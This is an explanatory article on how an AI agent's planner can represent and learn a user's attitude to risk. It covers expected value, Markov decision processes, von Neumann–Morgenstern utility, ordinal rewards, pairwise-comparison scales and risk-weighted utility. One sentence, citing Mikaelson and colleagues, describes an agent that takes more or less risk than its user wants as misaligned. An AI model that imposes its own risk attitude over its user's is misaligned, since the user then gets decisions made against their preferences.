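# Representing a user's risk attitude when an AI agent plans under uncertainty for them

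## What is a risk attitude, and why does a planner need one?

A risk attitude is how a person trades a better average result against the spread of possible results, or against the bad results among them. Economists developed a formal theory of it in the mid-twentieth century, with people who make their own choices in mind, such as investors and buyers of insurance. People now let AI agents book their trips or invest their savings, and an agent rarely knows how a course of action will turn out. Its planner, the part that compares courses of action, needs a way to rank a safe option against a riskier one that is better on average.

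Suppose an agent can either secure 40 for its user or take a 50% chance of 100 and otherwise get nothing. Two users may both prefer 100 to 40 and 40 to nothing, and agree that the chance is 50%. One may still want the 40 and the other the chance of 100, without either being wrong about the facts.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give a more everyday example of the choice. Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner out. A fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and each has about an even chance of getting a table. A mediocre restaurant will certainly seat them. Both value dinner at the fashionable place at more than twice dinner at the other. Nate tries his luck, and Kate books the mediocre place. An AI assistant that knew only these values and the odds would have no reason to send them to different restaurants, so one of them would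 be unhappy with the result.

### Certainty equivalents and risk premiums

In economics, a gamble (also called a lottery or a prospect) is an option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, whether or not anyone is betting. Its expected value is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The gamble above has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Over many plays, the average payment comes close to 50, although no single play pays that amount.

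The gamble's expected value is 10 higher than the sure 40, but expected value leaves out much about a gamble. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare three bets. The first wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The second wins 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. The third is a draw from a million balls, where one ball wins 5,500,000 and each of the others loses 1. All three have an expected value of 4.5 (very nearly, for the third), yet hardly anyone would be indifferent between them.

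Economists describe how a person feels about a gamble by its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. One way to find it is to hold the gamble fixed and vary the sure amount until the person's choice switches. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) do this with language models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offering them a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and sure amounts from 5 to 15. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value minus its certainty equivalent. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes it as the most income a person would give up to be rid of the risk. Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, also calls it the "insurance premium".

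A person is risk-averse towards the gamble if their certainty equivalent is below 50, risk-neutral if it is exactly 50, and risk-seeking if it is above 50. If Kate's certainty equivalent is 30, her risk premium is 20 and she takes the sure 40. Someone whose certainty equivalent is 45 is also risk-averse, with a premium of 5, but takes the gamble because 45 is more than 40. Risk-neutral and risk-seeking users take it too. So an agent that sees a user take the gamble learns only that their certainty equivalent is at least 40, which fits all three attitudes. If the user takes the sure 40 instead, the agent learns that they are risk-averse, because they gave up 10 on average for certainty.

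Even then, the label may fit a person's choice in one gamble but not in another. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same people buy both lottery tickets and flight insurance, according to the HET Website. Risk aversion is the most common attitude, at least in the laboratory. In experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues summarise, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, 13–29% risk-neutral and 6–15% risk-seeking.

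"Risk-averse" can describe more than one attitude to risk. Suppose the agent could add a one-in-a-hundred chance of a further 1,000 to the sure 40. This would widen the spread of outcomes but leave the worst outcome at 40. Someone who dislikes spread itself has a reason to hesitate, but someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes, which is the attitude Clatterbuck and colleagues concentrate on, does not. People may also prefer the sure thing for reasons unrelated to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a person who takes a small certain sum over a small chance of a much larger one may want certainty, or may simply have no use for so much money.

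### A trip as a Markov decision process

An agent usually has to act, see what happens and act again. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), and a rail journey illustrates its parts. *Connection Scan Algorithm* (2017), a paper on searching timetables, gives the example of a trip from Karlsruhe to Berlin with a change at Mannheim. If the first train runs late and the traveller misses the direct train to Berlin, they can still take a later route with another change at Hanover.

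Some invented details turn this into the familiar choice. The traveller is going to a party in Berlin. A slow through train also runs from Karlsruhe and arrives in time for the last part of the party. The agent's designer has scored the possible results: 100 for the whole party, 40 for the last part, 0 for reaching Berlin after it ends, and −20 for giving up at Mannheim and going home with the fare spent.

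The states of the MDP are the situations the traveller can be in: at Karlsruhe, at Mannheim in time, at Mannheim too late, or at the end of the journey. The actions are what the agent can choose in each state, such as the slow or the fast train at Karlsruhe. The transitions give the probability of each next state. The fast train leads to Mannheim in time or to Mannheim too late, with probability one half each. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward is the number the model assigns to an action in a state, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the whole run.

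A policy specifies which action to take in each situation, so unlike a fixed route, it can respond to events. Liu, Blandin and Samaranayake (2018), in *Stochastic on-time arrival problem in transit networks*, compute policies for passengers who may do better to skip the first suitable bus and wait for an express, depending on how long they have already waited and which line arrives first. The Berlin trip has three policies worth comparing.

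| Policy | Possible returns | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Slow through train | 40 for certain | 40 |
| Fast train; continue via Hanover after a missed connection | 100 or 0, equally likely | 50 |
| Fast train; go home after a missed connection | 100 or −20, equally likely | 40 |

The slow train and the Hanover policy are the sure 40 and the gamble again, with trains in place of the coin.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, write the return of a policy π over H steps as

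R^π = r(x₁, a₁) + r(x₂, a₂) + … + r(x_H, a_H),

where x_t is the state at step t, a_t the action that the policy picks there, and r the reward. For tasks with no fixed end, Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, multiplies a reward that comes k steps later by γ^k, with a discount factor γ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The trip is short enough to do without discounting.

The classical objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return, max E[R^π]. A planner can do this by working backwards. If the traveller reaches Mannheim too late, going to Hanover (0) is better than going home (−20), so that state is worth 0. If the traveller arrives in time, the direct train is waiting, and the state is worth 100. The fast train from Karlsruhe is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is more than 40, so the planner chooses it. This step generalises to the Bellman equation, in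 which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the probability-weighted average of the best values available afterwards, with discounting where it applies.

### The highest expected return as a risk attitude

Wherever chance enters that calculation, the planner replaces the possible results with their average, so it discards their spread before comparing options. Its certainty equivalent for the gamble is exactly 50, which makes it risk-neutral, and Farhi calls the approach "risk-neutral control". The policy of going home after a missed connection has an expected return of 40, the same as the slow train. This objective therefore rates a guaranteed part of the party as equal to a coin flip between the whole party and a wasted day. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) makes the general point that policies with the same expected return can have very different distributions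 of returns, and hence different levels of risk. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) treats the standard objective as one member of a family governed by a single number. Setting that number to zero gives the ordinary average, and the risk-averse and risk-seeking objectives lie on opposite sides of zero.

A planner designed to deal with risk can easily end up risk-neutral. *Connection Scan Algorithm* notes that a risk-averse traveller will not want a train that is likely to run late and has no reasonable backup. To address this, it minimises the expected arrival time, averaged over kept and missed connections. This penalises the risky train only by as much as its delays worsen the average. Suppose the risky train arrives at 18:00 nine times in ten and at 23:00 otherwise. Its expected arrival time is 18:30, so the method ranks it above a train that always arrives at 18:35. A traveller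 with a concert ticket for 20:00 would probably prefer the dependable train. Liu and colleagues observe that most route-planning services also offer the trip with the least expected time, whereas someone with a flight to catch cares more about a high probability of being on time.

The planner is risk-neutral only in whatever the reward measures. Suppose the designer scores the last part of the party at 60 instead of 40. The ranking of the results and the objective stay the same, but the planner now picks the slow train because 60 is more than 50. It is still risk-neutral in points, but its choices may look cautious or bold when measured in hours at the party, depending on how the designer converted hours into points.

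Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that designers of artificial agents standardly write down an objective function, which scores how well an outcome meets the agent's goals, and then program or train the agent to maximise the expected score. This makes the agent risk neutral towards the score, which Thoma thinks people in the field seldom acknowledge. Her example is a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. If all lives count equally, the score should rise in proportion to the number saved, so the designer cannot rescore the outcomes to make the centre more cautious. The centre must take the gamble, even if the chance of success falls to 34%, because the expected number of lives saved is still 0.34 × 3 = 1.02. Thoma expects that many people would save the one, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that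 choice.

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", a well-known defence of the expected-return objective, holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. A designer who accepts it for a user's goals has to build the user's attitude to risk into the reward, while one who rejects it needs another objective, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share of returns. Either way, the agent has to choose between the slow train and the fast one, and any rule it uses amounts to a risk attitude. A designer who gives the matter no thought usually ends up with an agent that is risk-neutral towards the reward. Mikaelson and colleagues consider an agent that is too risky or too cautious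 on its user's behalf to be misaligned with the user to that extent.

### Chance, ambiguity and ignorance about the user

So far, we have assumed that the probability of missing the connection is known to be one half. An agent may also be unsure of other things, which are easy to confuse with this kind of chance.

The agent may have years of records showing that half the connections on an old line failed, but no records for a newly opened line, where one half is only its best guess. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an ambiguity-averse person as someone who minds variance only when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Such a user could accept the fast train on the old line and refuse it on the new one. The literature does not always separate the two cases. Farhi, for example, uses "risk" both for variability from randomness in the process and for variability from not knowing the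 true state of the world. The distinction also gets lost in practice. *Connection Scan Algorithm* lacks delay data, so it uses a synthetic formula whose only real criterion is that it be "intuitively reasonable", and the planner then calculates with the resulting probabilities exactly as it would with measured ones.

The agent may also be unsure about the user. It can know that the chance is exactly one half without knowing whether it is working for Nate or for Kate. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment in which people instruct an AI agent that will later choose between lotteries for them, starts from the observation that people cannot fully articulate their preferences. An agent that is unsure about its user might take the sure 40 only to hedge between two guesses, and an onlooker could not tell this from faithful service to someone risk-averse.

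More delay records would reduce the ambiguity about the new line, and a well-chosen question might reduce the agent's ignorance about the user. Neither would remove the risk from a connection that is known to fail half the time, so somebody still has to decide whether the fast train is worth that risk. The subject here is that decision when the probabilities are known. Thoma limits her discussion of artificial agents in the same way.

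An agent that makes such decisions for a user needs to represent the user's risk attitude in a form the planner can calculate with, and to learn that attitude from what the user says or does. The agent or its designer must also decide whether to use the attitude at all, since philosophers disagree about whether someone choosing for another person should defer to that person's view of risk. Because the agent can get any of this wrong, someone has to be able to notice mistakes such as repeatedly putting a traveller on the fast train when they would rather have taken the slow one.

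## When is a ranking of outcomes enough, and when must preferences be cardinal?

The simplest description of what a user wants is a ranking of the possible outcomes. Suppose Ines and Omar are going to a party in Berlin, and both rank catching the whole party (A) first, catching only the last part (B) second, and arriving after it ends (C) last. The slow train leads to B for certain, and the fast train gives an even chance of A or C. If A scores 1 and C scores 0 for both of them, B scores 0.8 for Ines and 0.3 for Omar. The fast train has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for each of them, so Ines takes the slow train and Omar takes the fast one. An agent that knew only their rankings could not work out which train each of them prefers.

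A ranking represents ordinal preferences, which don't specify how much better one result is than another. The 0.8 and the 0.3 are cardinal utilities, numbers whose differences can be compared. For Ines, the difference in utility between C and B is four times the difference between B and A.

An agent cannot fill this gap with arbitrary numbers that preserve the ranking, because the choice of numbers can change the plan. Rescoring the last part of the party from 40 to 60, for example, left the ranking unchanged but made the planner switch to the slow train. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) describes an MDP in which the agent can repeatedly collect a small reward, or collect a large one with a 50% chance of having to spend the next step returning for no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the risky action is better when the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 (an expected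 discounted total of 3.2 against 2), but the safe action is better when they are 10, 9 and 0 (18 against 16).

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (vNM) showed when a person's choices between gambles determine cardinal utilities. Their theorem assumes four axioms about preferences between gambles, whose prizes may themselves be gambles.

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
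- **Transitivity.** A person who likes Y at least as much as X, and Z at least as much as Y, likes Z at least as much as X.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- **Independence.** If the person likes Y at least as much as X, this stays true when both become part of a larger gamble with the same probability and the same alternative prize.

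All four axioms can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether everyone can compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, as completeness requires. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone whose preferences run in a circle would pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they had at the start. Continuity implies that any outcome, however bad, can be worth risking if its probability is small enough. Many people would reject any gamble between death and winning $10, yet they would cross a road, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 note. The best-known counterexamples are to independence, and they bear on whether utilities can express every reasonable attitude to risk.

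According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ),

where pₖ is the probability of outcome Oₖ. The function is unique once someone has chosen its zero and its unit.

The proof builds u by substitution. Suppose a third train gives A with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.3. By continuity, Ines likes some gamble between A and C exactly as much as B, and in her case that gamble gives A with probability 0.8. By independence, she can replace B with that gamble without changing how much she likes the train. For her, the train is then equivalent to a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 chance of A, with C otherwise. Omar's substitute for B has only a 0.3 chance of A, so his total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35.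 The fast train gives a 0.5 chance of A, so Ines prefers the third train to it and Omar does not. Any gamble can be reduced in this way to a single probability of the best outcome, which is its expected utility.

### The standard gamble

The 0.8 comes from a series of questions known as the standard gamble. The agent offers Ines either B for certain or a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. She keeps B at p = 0.5, takes the gamble at 0.9, keeps B at 0.7, and is indifferent at 0.8. With A's utility set to 1 and C's to 0, the gamble at p = 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so B's utility must also be 0.8. Omar is indifferent at p = 0.3.

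The standard gamble varies the probability rather than the sure outcome, so unlike the search for a certainty equivalent, it also works for outcomes that do not come in amounts, such as dinners or states of health. A list of five outcomes needs three probabilities, one for each outcome between the best and the worst. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) notes that health economists can use the method to assign numbers to states of health, but that these numbers measure how good the states are only if people are risk-neutral.

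### Which changes of scale are harmless

Any increasing transformation of the utilities preserves the ranking. For example, taking the square root of Omar's utilities turns 1, 0.3 and 0 into 1, 0.55 and 0. But B's utility is now higher than the fast train's expected utility of 0.5, so an agent using the new numbers would choose the slow train for him.

A positive affine transformation multiplies every utility by the same positive number a and then adds the same number b. It changes the expected utility of every gamble from EU to a × EU + b, so the gambles stay in the same order. Multiplying Ines's utilities by 100 and adding 20 gives 120, 100 and 20. The fast train's expected utility becomes 70, which is still less than the slow train's 100.

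No other transformation is safe for all gambles. The probability at which a user is indifferent between B and the gamble equals

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

Any function that predicts the same choices must give the same ratio for every intermediate outcome. The numbers for A and C, together with this ratio, determine the number for B. Two functions that fit the same user can therefore differ only in their zero point and unit.

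For the same reason, the utilities of two people are not on a common scale. Ines's 0.8 and Omar's 0.3 measure where B lies between A and C for each of them, so they do not show that Ines would enjoy the last part of the party more than Omar would. An agent that serves both would need a further assumption to add or average their utilities.

In an MDP, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is preferred. Weng, in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), proves that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant to each preserves the preferences between policies, as long as every policy collects rewards over the same number of steps. The Berlin trip doesn't meet that condition, because the slow train takes one action and the fast train takes two. Subtracting 20 from the reward for every action lowers the value of the slow train from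 40 to 20 and that of the Hanover policy from 50 to 10, so the planner switches to the slow train. Adding a constant to the return of the whole trip would not change the planner's choice.

### What a ranking does settle

If nothing is uncertain, the agent only has to pick the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. A ranking is also enough when there are only two possible outcomes, such as catching a flight or missing it. Every user who prefers catching the flight wants the policy with the highest probability of catching it, whatever utilities they assign to the two outcomes. Weng shows that the same holds for a reward that is either zero or one fixed positive amount. The sizes of the utilities start to matter when there is a third outcome ranked between the best and the worst.

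Even then, a ranking can sometimes decide between risky options. One option has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a probability of a result at least that good, and a higher probability for some outcome. The policies for the Berlin trip have these probabilities:

| Policy | Whole party | At least the last part | At least reaching Berlin |
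|---|---|---|---|
| Slow through train | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast train; continue via Hanover after a missed connection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fast train; go home after a missed connection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Continuing via Hanover dominates going home, since its probability is higher in the last column and at least as high in the others. No user with this ranking has a reason to plan on going home. Neither the slow train nor the Hanover policy dominates the other, because the slow train has a higher probability in the middle column and a lower one in the first.

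Every expected-utility maximiser with the same ranking agrees with a dominance verdict. If the outcomes have utilities x₁ < x₂ < … < x_d, then

EU = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) × P(at least outcome 2) + … + (x_d − x_{d−1}) × P(outcome d).

All the differences in brackets are positive, so raising any of the probabilities raises the expected utility, whatever the size of the differences. In *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, Weng (2017) proves the corresponding result for MDPs, replacing the probabilities with the expected number of rewards at or above each level.

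A planner can therefore use a ranking alone to discard dominated policies, but this often leaves too many. Weng points out that when a planner compares policies on several scales at once, the number of undominated policies can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In the Berlin trip only two remain, the two that Ines and Omar disagree about.

### Planning with ordinal rewards

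Some designers have only a ranking of outcomes. Weng gives the example of a robot crossing hostile ground, where each zone is rated safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes an ordinal-reward MDP as one in which the agent can tell which of two states is better, but not by how much. To choose between policies when neither dominates, the planner needs information beyond the ranking, which each method gets from a different source.

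One method that needs only a ranking of whole runs is to maximise a quantile. For a number τ between 0 and 1, a policy's τ-quantile is the result such that a share τ of runs turn out no better and the rest turn out no worse. The median is the quantile at τ = 0.5. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) gives an algorithm that picks a target result and finds the policy most likely to reach or beat it. If that probability is high enough for the chosen τ, the algorithm tries a better target, and otherwise a worse one. Each step only distinguishes reaching the target from missing it, so the algorithm doesn't need cardinal utilities.

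The parameter τ represents the user's risk attitude. At τ = 0.4, the quantile of the fast train is C, because half of its runs end there, so the planner chooses the slow train. At τ = 0.6, the quantile of the fast train is A, so the planner chooses the fast train. At exactly 0.5, the fast train has a lower median of C and an upper median of A. In such cases, Weng lets the decision-maker choose how to combine the two, to express optimism or pessimism. Ines and Omar get the same train unless the agent gives them different values of τ, because the method does not take into account how good B is.

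Gilbert and colleagues count robustness as an advantage of quantiles, meaning that small changes in the numbers do not alter the plan. But the planner ignores everything beyond the quantile. If the connection at Mannheim fails 39% of the time, the fast train's quantile at τ = 0.4 is A, even if a missed connection would strand the traveller for a week. Quantile preferences can also break the independence axiom, and the policy that is best at the start may no longer be best halfway through.

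Weng's own proposal in 2011 was to judge a policy by how often its rewards are better than those of a reference point, such as an acceptable past run or a policy already in use. Suppose the reference for the Berlin trip is ten earlier journeys, eight of which ended in B and two in A. If each result's score is the share of those journeys that it equals or beats, A, B and C score 1, 0.8 and 0, which are Ines's utilities. If three of the journeys had ended in B and seven in A, the scores would have been 1, 0.3 and 0, and the planner would have chosen the option that suits Omar.

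So the reference point fixes a cardinal scale, as Weng acknowledges in the 2012 paper. Naming an acceptable run may well be easier than inventing numbers. But the earlier journeys may have ended as they did because of the timetable, in which case the railway's punctuality would determine the user's apparent attitude to risk. Conversely, Weng argues that a designer who spaces the rewards evenly, perhaps because this seems neutral, has implicitly chosen a reference in which every reward is equally common.

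A planner could avoid reference points and compare two policies directly, preferring the one more likely to give the better result. According to Weng, most work on learning from preferences between runs has used this rule. It rates the slow and the fast train as equal for everybody, since each gives the better result half the time. It can also violate transitivity by producing preferences that form a cycle. In an example in Weng's 2011 paper, with outcomes ranked from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), option X gives outcome 2 with probability 51% and outcome 5 otherwise. Option Y always gives outcome 3. Option Z gives outcome 1 with probability 49% and outcome 4 otherwise. X beats Y 51% of the time, Y beats Z 51% of the time, and Z beats X about 74% of the time.

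### Scales from pairwise comparisons

AI developers often learn what people want by asking which of two things they prefer. If Ines and Omar answer consistently, both choose A over B, B over C and A over C. Their answers are identical, and no further questions about these sure outcomes would reveal the 0.8 or the 0.3.

Real answers are not perfectly consistent, and the Bradley–Terry model uses this to obtain a scale. It assumes that the probability of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores r:

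P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two options have equal scores, the user chooses each with a probability of 50%. If the scores differ by 1, the user chooses the higher-scoring option with a probability of 73%, and if they differ by 2, 88%. If a user chooses A over B in 73% of trials and B over C in 88%, the model puts C at 0, B at 2 and A at 3. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores put B at about 0.67.

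This number looks like a vNM utility, but Bradley–Terry derives it from how often a person changes their answer, whereas the standard gamble measures what chance of A would compensate them for giving up B. More noise in every answer shrinks all the differences in proportion and leaves B's position on the scale unchanged. But if A and B are harder to tell apart for some unrelated reason, such as a confusing description, the gap between them shrinks and B moves up the scale, even though the user may be just as willing to take the fast train as before.

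Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, model each choice as picking the option with the highest sum of a fixed score and a random error. This gives the logistic formula when the errors have a particular distribution. As the errors shrink to zero, the choices reveal only the ranking of the scores, not their scale. To read the scores as cardinal utilities, they have to assume that the scores are a positive affine transformation of the utilities.

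Comparing gambles instead of sure outcomes adds risk to the data, but the noise can still mislead. Buchanan and Foster cite a result by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester about models of this kind. With some common utility functions, the difference in utility between two gambles approaches zero as risk aversion grows. The model then predicts that an extremely risk-averse person chooses almost at random, so the same mixture of answers may fit both moderate and extreme risk aversion.

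### Does alignment need cardinal feedback?

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers who train language models on pairwise comparisons collect the wrong kind of data. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error in reply to one prompt, and another improves spelling and style in reply to two others. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement 0.2, the first model is far better.

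Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Suppose one model is better on the first prompt and another is better on the second, and two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They give identical answers to every comparison, so any algorithm selects the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. Ines and Omar pose the same problem, with chance events in place of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum note that their setting is mathematically a version of expected utility theory, with the prompt as the uncertain state of the world.

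In their view, the Bradley–Terry scale does not fix the algorithm's problem. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling error over the same response with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would give both improvements the same importance. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, which is not enough to work out how often people would choose each.

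Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. Earlier researchers had avoided cardinal feedback because they feared it would be noisy, badly calibrated and tiring to give. The labellers reported that the new question took about 6–10% longer.

In one experiment, labellers also said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the payments selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. The gain was smaller in ordinary chatbot training, where both methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers weighted the cases by what people would pay, the payment method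 led by 56.7% to 52.8%, but it did worse on style.

The theorem is sound, but it does not show that people must supply numbers. The answer to a yes-or-no question can provide cardinal information if the question poses the right trade-off, such as whether someone would prefer the medical correction to both of the small improvements together. The standard gamble consists entirely of such questions. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as a possible way to collect cardinal feedback in future.

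Their payment scale is cardinal, but it isn't necessarily the vNM scale. It rests on the assumption that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1. Suppose an agent must choose between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Every user would pay up to $40 for the $40 and up to $100 for the $100, so if nothing is 0 and $100 is 1, the sure option is 0.4 for everyone and the gamble has an expected value of 0.5. A planner that maximised expected value on this scale would always take the gamble, even for a user who would accept a certain $30 in its place.

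## Does the utility function already contain the risk attitude?

If a user finds a guaranteed $30 as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, the standard gamble gives $30 a utility of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $100. The 0.5 could mean that the first $30 does the user as much good as the next $70 would, or that every dollar is worth the same to them and they dislike gambling.

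### Two readings of the same numbers

The first explanation goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, illustrate it with a person who prefers a billion dollars to an even chance of two billion because they value what the first billion buys more than what the second would. On this reading, utility measures how much a person values an outcome. In 1952, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage cautioned against reading vNM utility this way. They took the function to represent only a person's attitude to risk, and Friedman thought "choice-generating function" was a better name for it.

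*Between Worlds* (Moscati and Zappia, 2024) credits Daniel Ellsberg with being the first to clarify the unusual sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used the word "utility". Earlier economists had wanted to measure satisfaction, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived their numbers from choices between gambles. Ellsberg's 1954 article on measurable utility explained that the two methods could give different results for the same person.

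If utility only summarises choices between gambles, its curvature is the risk attitude, and the planner doesn't need to represent that attitude separately. If utility measures value, a planner that maximises its expectation is risk-neutral towards value, like Thoma's rescue centre. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* gives the example of a patient who values every remaining year of life equally and can either lose 2 years for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18, an expected loss of 1.8. If the patient prefers the certain loss, the designer has to either bend the utility function, which then no longer measures how much the patient values the years, or represent the risk attitude separately. Health economists often score states of health by asking questions that involve no risk and then maximise the expected score, which treats every patient as risk-neutral, whatever the patient would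 choose.

People who argue about utilitarianism also disagree over these two readings. John Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking all satisfy the vNM axioms, and that the overall ranking follows the individual ones wherever they all agree. He proved that the overall ranking then maximises a sum of people's vNM utilities, and took this as support for utilitarianism, which adds up well-being. Amartya Sen objected that vNM numbers are useful for predicting choices under uncertainty but need not be used to discuss welfare, and Harsanyi called Sen's separate vocabulary a "camouflage operation".

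Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sides with Harsanyi and calls the criticism a "semantic storm in a teacup". On her account, words such as "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi had no separate quantity to confuse with vNM utility. John Broome has also suggested that our idea of how much better one outcome is than another may come from weighing outcomes against chances. John Weymark, who had developed Sen's criticism, conceded in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that Broome and Mathias Risse had rightly pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. He did not think it was enough to vindicate Harsanyi.

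If Greaves is right, a designer can define how good an outcome is in vNM units, but must still estimate the utilities from the user's choices between gambles rather than from ratings or payments.

### Measuring curvature

Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt gave economists their standard measure of how sharply a utility function bends, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion:

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x).

The slope u′ is the utility that one more unit of x would add, and u″ is the rate at which this slope changes. Dividing by u′ cancels the unit of utility, so every vNM function that fits the same user gives the same coefficient. For the utility function √x, the coefficient is 1/(2x), which is 0.005 at x = 100. The risk premium for a small gamble is about half the coefficient times the variance. A coin flip for plus or minus 10 has a variance of 100, so a user with this utility function and x = 100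 would give up about 0.25 to avoid it.

The coefficient measures the bend without explaining it. Economists usually hold that expected utility theory cannot separate a declining value of money from a dislike of risk, and Menahem Yaari complained in 1987 that these were "horses of different colors". Alaoui and Penta show that both can be present in one utility function. They imagine a second good, a yardstick, that a person can trade against money when no risk is involved. Having more or less of it does not affect the person's choices between money gambles. If f(m) is the amount of this good that is worth as much as m in money, the person's utility must be u(m) = g(f(m)), where g is either a straight line or an exponential curve. A single number α describes the bend of g, which they call the attitude to "pure risk". The coefficient then splits into two parts:

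A_u(m) = α f′(m) + A_f(m).

Suppose f(m) = √m and α = 0.1. At m = 100, the declining value of money and the dislike of risk each contribute 0.005, half of the user's risk aversion. At m = 2,500, the declining value of money contributes 0.0002 and the dislike of risk contributes 0.001. Alaoui and Penta use this separation to explain why rich people still buy insurance.

Choices between money gambles reveal only the combined effect of how the user values money and their attitude to risk. To separate the two, an agent would also have to learn how the user trades money against some other good when nothing is uncertain. The result depends on which good is used, because the method treats every unit of it as equally valuable. Franz Dietrich's *Welfare vs. Utility* (2025) likewise describes utility as combining welfare and the attitude to risk in welfare, and concludes that Harsanyi tacitly assumed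 a society that is neutral towards such risk.

### Rabin's argument about small gambles

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that the curvature of utility over total wealth cannot plausibly explain why people avoid small gambles. His argument uses only the shape of the utility function, so it applies whatever the utility values represent.

Suppose a user turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, and would do so at any level of wealth. The $100 they might lose must then be worth at least as much to them as the $110 they might win. If the slope of the utility function falls as wealth rises, the slope $110 above their present wealth can be at most 10/11 of the slope $100 below it. So with every further $210 of wealth, the value of an extra dollar shrinks to at most 10/11 of what it was. If the user's next dollar is worth 1, all possible winnings together, however large,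 are worth at most

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310.

For losses, the value of a dollar grows by at least a tenth for every $210 lost, so losing $2,000 lowers the user's utility by more than 3,100 units. They would have to refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $1 billion. Rabin's tighter calculation gives the same result for a loss of $1,000.

Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one. The argument assumes that the user would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, and someone might accept it if they were rich. But an agent that represents what it learns from a user's small purchases as curvature in utility over wealth will still probably turn down investments the user wants. The user's reluctance to take small bets probably comes from something other than this curvature, such as the weight they give to the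 worse result or a particular dislike of losses.

### A separate risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak starts from the form of expected utility that explained dominance, in which the probability of doing at least that well multiplies each improvement on the worst outcome. She applies a risk function r to those probabilities. If the outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility of an option is

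REU = u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(P(xₙ)) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

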